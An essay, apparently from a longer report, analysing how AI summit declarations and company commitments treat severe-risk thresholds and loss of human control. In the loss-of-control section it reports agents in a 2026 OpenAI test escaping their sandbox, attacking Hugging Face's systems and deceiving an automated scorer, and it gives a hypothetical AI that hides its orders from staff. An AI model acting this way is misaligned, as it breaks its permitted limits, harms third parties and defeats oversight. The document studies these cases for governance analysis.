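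The word "meaningfully" is hard to interpret. A library also assists people who want to make poison, and nobody would call that a severe risk. Jackson and colleagues criticise a similar phrase, "meaningful uplift", which AI companies and researchers use for the extra ability a model gives an attacker. They think the phrase identifies the right concern but is not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. In the invented example, the model made each attacker ten times as likely to succeed, which most people would call meaningful. People would probably disagree about whether only doubling the chance was meaningful.

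Alongside this example, the ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with international law. They mention human rights law, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ban the two kinds of weapon. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery away from non-state actors. The ministers' example closely resembles this requirement but leaves out nuclear weapons. They add "in accordance with each state's obligations", so a state that has not joined a treaty does not become bound by it by endorsing the statement.

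This was a safe example for a joint text, because nearly all governments already condemn these weapons and it mentions only non-state actors. But it leaves out governments that use a frontier model to develop a nerve agent, even though governments have more money and better laboratories than terrorist groups. The conventions already forbid their members to do this, which may be why the ministers saw no need to mention it. A group that works for a government without belonging to it is a borderline case. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley proposal that follows up on the Seoul promises, names state-affiliated attackers alongside terrorists.

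The absence of cyberattacks is more surprising, since cybersecurity had been among the governments' chief concerns at Bletchley. The only attacks by hackers that the ministers mentioned were those on a model's own safeguards. By contrast, Raman and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered cyberattacks in their safety frameworks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and other researchers at Berkeley explored what a threshold for this danger could look like. The ministers gave no reason for the omission. Perhaps many governments would have found a common line harder to accept because they carry out cyber operations themselves, but this is a guess.

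The ministers also do not count economic collapse as a severe risk. They discuss work under the heading of innovation, where they hope AI will "reduce the burden on employees" and want workers retrained. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, include socioeconomic disruption and discrimination. They expect the most probable harm to come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems in critical fields, through lost jobs or biased decisions on a large scale.

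Such harms may well deserve as much attention as chemical weapons, but they fit badly into the ministers' scheme. Testing one model can show whether it helps people make a toxin, but not whether thousands of firms will use similar models to cut jobs in the same year.

The ministers did not exclude the risks they left out. They wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by the capabilities they named, without limiting the term to those capabilities, and their "full spectrum" of risks covers the rest. But a government opposing a threshold for cyberattacks could point out that it had never agreed to call them a severe risk.

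### What the ministers promised, and what the press release made of it

On the day of the ministers' meeting, the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was more cautious. In paragraph W3, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit.

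The wording of this sentence weakens the commitment throughout. The ministers could change their plan or fall short of their ambition without breaking their word, and the ambition was only to have proposals, which governments could consider and then reject. The ministers also never called the thresholds "shared". Readers can reasonably infer that they had common thresholds in mind, since they wrote as a group about what "we" plan to identify, but they did not say that every country would use the same ones.

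Further down, the press release describes the ambition accurately, but the stronger version spread. A British minister told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", in a statement that Parallel Parliament reproduces. Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines". For Schuett and colleagues, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations, whereas the ministers' concept assumes that mitigations can help. The law firm Freshfields kept closer to the text in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, writing that the countries "set the ambition" to develop shared thresholds.

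Paragraph W3 gave readers reason to expect only that somebody would have put forward proposals by the Paris summit, whereas the stronger version would have led them to expect governments to arrive with common thresholds, or at least a joint draft.

China did not endorse the statement, although according to the press release its government representatives attended the summit in person and took part in that day's discussions on AI safety. The British government did not explain why China stayed out. Any threshold that grew out of the statement would have started without China, the most notable endorser at Bletchley besides the United States.

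### What became of the thresholds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, did the most substantial intergovernmental follow-up work. It opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in July 2024 and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. Forty-five people took part. That autumn, Schuett and colleagues, several of whom work at the OECD, invited 379 experts to a survey, and 166 responded. The OECD's expert group on the future of AI heard the survey's preliminary results in November 2024 (OECD, 2025). The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

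The survey contained 98 statements about thresholds, which the experts rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (average −1.43) and mildly opposed leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, researchers and the people affected (1.08). They agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes it hard to set risk thresholds (1.23). Their average rating was exactly 0 on whether a company should be barred from releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold.

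These answers show what experts wanted from a threshold, but the survey did not propose one. Schuett and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. They also acknowledged that they had not asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of government bodies that study and test advanced models, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the meeting as a step toward the Paris summit and announced the findings of a first joint testing exercise. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. It mentions thresholds only as an example of the criteria an assessor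 might use. The members also "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt their own assessments, which would make it hard to hold them to a common standard.

The OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute organised a two-hour side event on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. According to the programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025), it took place at a university in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute that month.

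The organisers' summary, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compares frontier AI with aviation. The American regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have little record of accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss its thresholds. The event ended with open questions, such as how to measure the risks and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

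Researchers outside government did produce proposals in time for the Paris summit. *AI risk thresholds*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, urged the countries that had endorsed the Seoul statement to take the first steps towards international thresholds in Paris, starting with interim ones. Raman and colleagues published their recommendations in the month of the summit, after a roundtable and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society. They called for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but did not set definite red lines themselves.

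On the most generous reading of paragraph W3, the ambition was partly met, because there were proposals that governments could have considered. But the ministers had not developed any of them together, and the governments in Paris did not adopt a shared threshold.

There is no sign that they have agreed on one since. In June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI companies had largely defined the existing thresholds. In January 2026, the British government was asked in Parliament whether it had a defined threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that his department "does not set thresholds" for dangers that belong to other departments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He named four that manage the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons,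 and one of them may have a threshold that it keeps secret. But Narayan did not mention any collaboration with other countries, although his department's head had announced after Seoul that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Part of the difficulty is technical. Soon after Seoul, Koessler and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by capabilities, and that it was unclear whether this kept the risk acceptable. Estimating the risk from a capability in the invented example requires knowing how many people want to attack, how often they would succeed with and without the model, and how many people each attack would kill. Tests of the model help estimate only one of these numbers. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that the success rate without AI will become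 harder to observe as more attackers use AI. In September 2026, they still described threshold definitions as "largely qualitative" or based on capabilities, and found no consensus on how best to model the risks.

Technical problems are only part of the explanation, because individual lawmakers have chosen numbers without waiting for better methods. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. This figure is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the danger. California passed a law that measures harm directly. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The British register requires 20 times as many deaths for a catastrophe. The choice between such figures depends on how much danger a society is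 willing to accept, which no calculation can settle. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU would have had to agree on that choice.

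## How the texts describe loss of human control

The governments used "catastrophic" and "severe" to describe how bad an outcome could be. Such an outcome could come about if people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, which researchers call loss of control. That phrase does not appear in any of the governments' summit texts, but milder ones do, and they did not simply fade from one summit to the next.

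| Text | Wording on control or oversight |
|---|---|
| Bletchley draft, 16 October 2023 (passages in Milligan and Deutsch) | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; "appropriate human oversight"; "prevent misuse and issues of control" |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (leaders), May 2024 | None |
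| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment"; "meaningful human oversight" |
| Paris draft of 30 January 2025 and final Statement | None |
| New Delhi draft of 10 February 2026 and final Declaration | None |

### From "seek" to "issues of control"

In the October draft, as Milligan and Deutsch quoted it, the most significant risks of frontier AI came from deliberate misuse or from "issues of control". The drafters explained the second phrase by saying that AI systems might seek more influence for themselves and leave people with less control. The final text, which the UK government published, omits this explanation and refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want it to.

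Suppose a company lets an AI system handle its purchasing. If the system misreads a form and orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, the staff cancel the order and correct the fault, and nothing in the system works against them. Now suppose the system scores well when orders go through quickly. The staff slow it down by checking orders, so it changes the settings to hide the orders from them. Here the system prevents correction, and a more capable system would be better at preventing it. The October draft described this second case. The final phrase covers both cases, but the Declaration does not explain the second.

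The final wording also divides the dangers into harm that people intend and unintended harm that occurs when something goes wrong. An AI system with aims of its own fits only in the second group, as a malfunction.

There are decent reasons to avoid the word "seek". People disagree about whether a computer program can want anything, and a government that thinks it can't would have had trouble endorsing the draft. The final phrase also covers more cases, because a badly designed system can do great damage without seeking influence, but it is a weaker warning. A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+" but noted that the governments had stopped short of alluding to an AI takeover.

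It is not clear who asked for the change, but the European Commission wanted the subject covered. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the EU wanted any common approach to follow its own legislation, including a focus on the ability of advanced systems "to lose control". The governments return to the subject later in the Declaration, where they encourage developers to be open about their plans for preventing "issues of control".

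### What participants said at Bletchley

The summit discussions came too late to change the Declaration, but they show how much more people were willing to say when no government had to endorse the result.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. According to the UK Government's summary, the participants thought the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed people to prompt them, generally failed at long-term plans and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve on all these points. They did not know whether anyone could build a system that would "substantially evade human oversight and control".

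They could not rule out an existential threat from future models, so they suggested that it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development more tightly, or even to pause it. They noted that this would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round the rules. They also wanted society to work out which decisions it should never hand to an AI system.

The roundtable on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expected AI systems to keep surprising even their creators and called for rigorous testing in secure conditions. The scientists' roundtable wanted "non-removable off switches". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that two members of the US Congress proposed something similar in July 2026, introducing a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend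 or shut them down.

The Declaration mentions neither a pause nor an off switch. Their absence does not prove that governments rejected them, since nobody could add anything to the text by then. But the British hosts had called Teo's session "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", so they, at least, had no objection to the phrase "loss of control".

### Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement

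Six months later, the leaders at Seoul wrote nothing about loss of control, but their ministers wrote more about it than the governments had at Bletchley. In paragraph 1.4, which the Australian government reprints, the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and they give examples of how a model might do this.

Safeguard circumvention means getting past a limit people have placed on a system, such as a filter, a monitoring program or an isolated test environment. Manipulation and deception means steering people or giving them false beliefs, for instance by behaving well only during tests. Autonomous replication and adaptation means a system copies itself to other computers and changes itself or its methods to keep running, in this case without "explicit human approval or permission". This last example comes closest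 to the October draft, because a system running where its owners can't reach it has gained influence that they have lost.

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is how readily it tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives ten million tasks a year, tries to evade human oversight in one task out of 100,000, and succeeds in half of its attempts. That makes 100 attempts and 50 successes a year. If further training cuts the attempts to one in ten million tasks, the model averages one attempt and half a success a year, although it is no less capable. A tester who measured only capability would miss this improvement, and would also miss an increase in attempts.

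When discussing chemical and biological weapons in the previous paragraph, the ministers mention only capability. In those cases, a human attacker supplies the intention. A model may evade oversight without a human attacker, so it matters what the model tends to do on its own.

"Propensity" also restores part of the meaning that the Bletchley governments gave up when they dropped "seek". It avoids the argument about whether machines want things, since a thing can have a propensity without wanting anything, as glass has a propensity to shatter.

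However, propensity is hard to measure. A tester can ask a model to demonstrate a capability, but has to look for a propensity in what the model does unasked, and a model prone to deception may behave differently when it detects a test. This may be why the ministers' plans in paragraph W3 include defining dangerous capabilities but do not mention propensities.

In the rest of paragraph 1.4, the ministers ask for more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can act over many steps on their own. They also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. At Bletchley, the governments had written of issues "relating to alignment", while here the ministers name misalignment directly. Journalists noticed the passage, and an AFP report published in The Star as *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul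 summit* mentioned AI's "ability to dodge human control" in its first sentence.

Paragraph 1.4 is the strongest evidence that the wording did not weaken steadily from summit to summit. Use of the word "catastrophic" began to decline at Seoul, but the language on control became more exact in the six months between Bletchley and Seoul. Loss of control went from one of several "substantial risks" to a possible source of "severe" ones.

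The clause in the Seoul ministers' statement had narrower backing than the Bletchley wording. The leaders' declaration at Seoul contained nothing like it, and China, which had accepted "issues of control" at Bletchley, did not endorse the ministers' statement. The ministers also hedged twice, saying the risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability or propensity. But they described the danger clearly enough for someone to check a model for it, which the Bletchley phrase was too vague to allow.

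### Silence in Paris and New Delhi

Neither the Paris Statement (Prime Minister of Canada copy) nor the New Delhi Declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade copy) has a clause on control, oversight or autonomy. The closest phrases are "human-centric" in the Paris Statement and a hope in the New Delhi Declaration that AI could be "made to serve humanity".

Nobody seems to have cut a clause on loss of human control from the Paris or New Delhi texts at the last minute. The Paris draft of 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full, has no such clause, and neither does the New Delhi draft of 10 February 2026 from the Council of the EU. Earlier drafts may have included one.

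Experts continued to discuss loss of human control. Before the Paris summit, nearly 100 of them published a scientific report that covered "loss of control" scenarios, as the AI company Anthropic noted in its statement *Paris AI Summit*. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes side events in Paris with a particular focus on the loss of human control. The experts' 2026 report again included scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and linked them to the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

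Singapore endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, neither of which has a clause on loss of control. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, has a section on assessing that risk. Endorsing a text without such a clause is therefore poor evidence that a government has stopped worrying about loss of control.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

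In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, could carry out cyberattacks. Hundreds of the agents joined in an attack that went beyond the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees did not direct or oversee the attack and did not know about it for several days.

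The reasons for calm at Teo's roundtable no longer applied, because these agents had kept working towards a goal for days and had acted on a real company's systems. The incident happened five months after the New Delhi summit, so no summit text refers to it, but it can be compared with the description in paragraph 1.4.

Most of the description fits. The agents circumvented a safeguard by getting out of the test environment. They also hid their cheating, which is deception, although they were mainly trying to deceive a computer program. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's request and found that the agents put nearly all their effort into convincing the automated scorer that they had solved the tasks legitimately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

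An agent that fools a scoring program also evades human oversight, because people rely on such programs when nobody can read everything that hundreds of agents do. A government could still reasonably object that OpenAI's failure to notice for days does not prove the agents were good at evasion, since Forlini also reports that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Forlini does not report that the agents copied themselves to other computers, but the clause does not require this, because the ministers gave replication only as an example.

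The incident also shows why the ministers were right to include propensity. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and traced the agents' behaviour back more than two months, according to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*. It found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22 per cent. Tests of the same models on easy tasks might have found nothing wrong.

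METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. These cases make it harder to treat the July incident as peculiar to one company's models.

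In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thinks people who use them mistake a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a system's behaviour) for autonomy, when the system was working on a task people had given it. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that talk of a model "going rogue" lets the company blame its own failed experiment on the model.

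This objection has merit, because OpenAI built the test and told the agents to act as attackers. But it counts more against applying the October 2023 draft than against applying paragraph 1.4. The draft applies only if the agents sought influence for themselves, and METR and Redwood found that they were mostly trying to get cheated answers past the scorer. Paragraph 1.4 requires only that they tended to evade oversight, and a faulty reward function can give a model that tendency. The ministers do not excuse the company either, since in the next paragraph they reaffirm the "particular responsibility" of developers. The final Bletchley phrase also fits the case, because OpenAI called the behaviour unintended, but it would fit almost any malfunction.

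It is harder to decide whether the incident reveals a severe risk. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that observers consider it the first real case of loss of control, but that the immediate consequences were limited. Limited damage does not rule out a severe risk, because the ministers judged severity by the danger a model would pose without mitigations. The test came fairly close to that condition, since the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

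On the other hand, the ministers wanted assessors to consider capabilities "in context", and this context was unusual. OpenAI had asked for cyberattacks and had let some of the agents reason for far longer than the models available to its customers can. A model that evades oversight under these conditions may hardly ever do so during ordinary tasks, such as helping someone with a tax return.

The agents' capability and propensity to evade oversight probably qualify as a source of severe risk under the Seoul ministers' statement. The ministers listed such evasion as a possible source without requiring deaths or large losses first, and it is hard to think of a clearer case than an attack by hundreds of agents that their own developer failed to notice. But the ministers wrote only that evasion "could" pose severe risks, and they never set a threshold for deciding whether a given case does. A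 government can therefore call the incident an ordinary security breach without contradicting anything it endorsed at Seoul.

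## "Intolerable" risk: what the companies promised at Seoul

The day before ministers met at Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define for itself the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it cannot keep below that point. The ministers did not set a threshold of their own, and the governments' summit texts contain no comparable promise to halt development or release.

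### From assessing a risk to stopping work

The commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, consist of an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe a procedure.

Paragraph I commits companies to assessing the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should cover what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work. They should also consider the results of outside tests, but only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that it doesn't need them.

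Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". An intolerable risk is therefore a severe risk that has reached the company's threshold and that the company has not adequately mitigated. The company also monitors how close its models are to the thresholds. It should explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would be intolerable.

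Under paragraph III, companies describe how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft.

Under Paragraph IV, each company sets out what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. It continues development and deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

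Suppose the developer of the invented model from the discussion of severe risks has set its own threshold at ten expected deaths a year. It may release the model with safeguards that reduce the risk to 4.5 expected deaths a year. If the safeguards turn out to leave 13.5, the developer has to improve them before release, and if no safeguard can get the figure below ten, it has to give up the model.

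The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave this last promise a prominent place. It also quotes outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe, and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

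### Accountability without an outside judge

The remaining paragraphs cover how companies keep to the procedure and what they tell others about it. In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in better risk assessment, thresholds and mitigations, and in paragraph VI to assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work. The heading above paragraph VI uses the word "accountable", but the accountability is internal, and no outsider gains a right to inspect a company, demand documents or impose a penalty.

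In Paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. It should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their compliance. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply without involving any of these groups, as long as it says so.

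The introduction adds some current good practices, such as publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. It also contains the document's only deadline, which was for each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris.

### Who decides what is severe

The companies did not define "severe" or, unlike the ministers, give an example of a severe risk. Each company therefore chooses which dangers to cover, sets the threshold, and judges whether its own model has reached it.

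The choice of threshold can matter more than the procedure that follows. If a rival developer had set its threshold at 100 expected deaths a year instead of ten, it could release the hypothetical model without safeguards, at 90 expected deaths a year, and still keep its promise under paragraph IV. It would have to explain the threshold publicly, and embarrassment might deter it from setting one that high, but nobody could overrule its choice.

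The frameworks that companies have published cover different risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its framework has no category for a model that evades human oversight, which the ministers listed as a possible source of severe risk. Cohere, a Canadian company, includes malware, child sexual exploitation and output that leads to illegal discrimination.

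Even for biological weapons, which most of the frameworks cover, the companies use different tests. The table paraphrases thresholds that METR quotes.

| Company | Who gets help from the model | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
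| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Developing a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Synthesising a viable pandemic agent |

A model that could help a novice make a known nerve agent, but not a virus capable of starting a pandemic, would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Magic's. The companies also measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

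Governments have only a little influence over these choices. Companies "should" define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". Those governments need not approve the thresholds, and companies from different countries would consult different governments. Yi Zeng, the Chinese researcher who had led a roundtable at Bletchley, raised this problem in the British announcement and asked for "interoperable" thresholds that would protect everyone.

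A company also has a motive to judge its own models leniently, because under a strict framework, reaching a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this incentive was one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its framework in 2026. The incentive is a good argument against badly designed thresholds, but a better one for having someone other than the developer decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

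California's Senate Bill 53 has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. The bill, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, but developers still choose these thresholds, which the bill describes as those "used by the large frontier developer".

### When a company raises its own threshold

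Suppose the developer whose threshold is ten expected deaths a year has a model on the market that adds eight, with safeguards in place. It expects its next model to add 13.5. Before it finishes training that model, it raises the threshold to 20 and publishes a page explaining why. Has it broken the promise it made at Seoul?

The text does not forbid this. According to the introduction, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and a company that changes its approach has to provide transparency, "including their reasons, through public updates". The introduction does not limit which reasons count. The developer could meet this requirement by writing that it had found evidence of fewer would-be attackers than it had thought, which would be a good reason to lower its estimate of the risk but a poor one for accepting more deaths. It could also meet the requirement by writing that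 its competitors have higher thresholds.

The best textual argument against the developer is that paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and a threshold that moves whenever a model approaches it can hardly be called pre-defined. But in this case the new threshold exists before the new model does, so it is still literally pre-defined.

The answer changes if the developer waits for the test results before raising the threshold. A finished model that scores 13.5 against a threshold of ten has exceeded the pre-defined threshold, so the developer's own procedure applies. Raising the threshold to 20 at that point would make the word "pre-defined" meaningless, and the better reading is that the companies promised not to do it. Keeping the change secret would also be a breach, because the companies promised to publish their reasons. However, an outsider could tell that the threshold was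 raised after the test only by knowing the test date, which the developer may not publish.

Real changes are harder to judge than this one because companies mostly write thresholds in words. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February, a model met the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, raises the threshold by requiring that the model be able to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, but lowers it by requiring only that the weapon be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19. This makes it hard to say which version is stricter, and a model that gave a team useful help with a moderately destructive weapon might not meet the threshold in either.

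Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in the same period. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July version has two alternative tests. One is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether AI progress has reached twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The July version is more precise but changes the baseline, so the same model could meet one version's threshold and not the other's.

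Anthropic promises in its policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the changes. The companies agreed to this kind of openness at Seoul. It lets readers see that a threshold has changed, but it doesn't give anyone a way to reverse the change.

### Twenty companies and twelve frameworks

Four more companies joined the original sixteen, bringing the total to twenty. They were Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

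An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what the companies have published, includes eleven frameworks, one of them only a draft from xAI. The edition is undated, but xAI released its draft in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Eleven is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number published by the deadline, though it may be slightly too high if some companies were a little late.

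| | Around the Paris deadline, early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen companies with a framework | 10, including xAI's draft | 10 |
| Later joiners with a framework | 1 (Magic) | 2 (Magic and NVIDIA) |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The total of twelve overstates the progress. The six original companies that had no framework in early 2025 still had none in December. According to the later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese companies had published such a framework. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026.

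Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI had missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for finalising the draft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that pointed this out, also rated the companies' policies against the commitments. It found that they fell short overall but praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

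A published framework may omit some of what the company promised. All twelve should include paragraph IV's commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, and only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

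By the end of 2025, six of the twenty companies that made the promise had turned both halves of it into company policy. The other fourteen had not necessarily acted dangerously. Some may have had no frontier model, or none near a severe risk. But they had all promised to write the procedure down before they needed to use it.

### Accusations of breach and Google's reply

The best-documented accusation concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google would not tell journalists whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. A Google product head said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", but the company had already opened the model to all its free users, according to TIME. Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests,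 22 days after the release. It added a 17-page account of its safety evaluations on 28 April.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by 60 British parliamentarians, and later by 63. The letter accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of breaching paragraph VIII in particular. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also told TIME which private testers had examined the model, and acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release.

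The wording of the commitments makes the accusation weaker than it first appears. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google maintained that it had done so. Outside results count only "as appropriate", so the companies did not promise outside tests before every release. They also set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the 22-day delay did not break one.

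The letter's strongest argument is based on Paragraph VIII. Google had promised to explain how governments and others were involved, but for months it refused to do so. However, the paragraph does not require an explanation for each model or set a deadline, so Google could argue that its eventual answer was enough.

The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports and name each model's testers and test dates. The Seoul text contains none of these. The parliamentarians are right that a model open to anyone on the internet has been deployed in any ordinary sense. Google's behaviour was at odds with the purpose of the commitments, but it is much harder to show that Google broke their specific wording.

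According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark was asked in July 2025 whether the British government had assessed Google's compliance. She answered that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She mentioned continuing discussions with developers and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini.

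Other companies drew similar complaints. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had joined the commitments (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. Nolan reports the decision as another apparent retreat from disclosure, but it follows fairly naturally from the companies' definition of frontier AI, with the developer again comparing the models itself.

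### The promise to stop, tested in 2026

Complaints about late reports concern transparency. The promise in paragraph IV is more important, and in 2026 two leading companies provided conflicting evidence about it.

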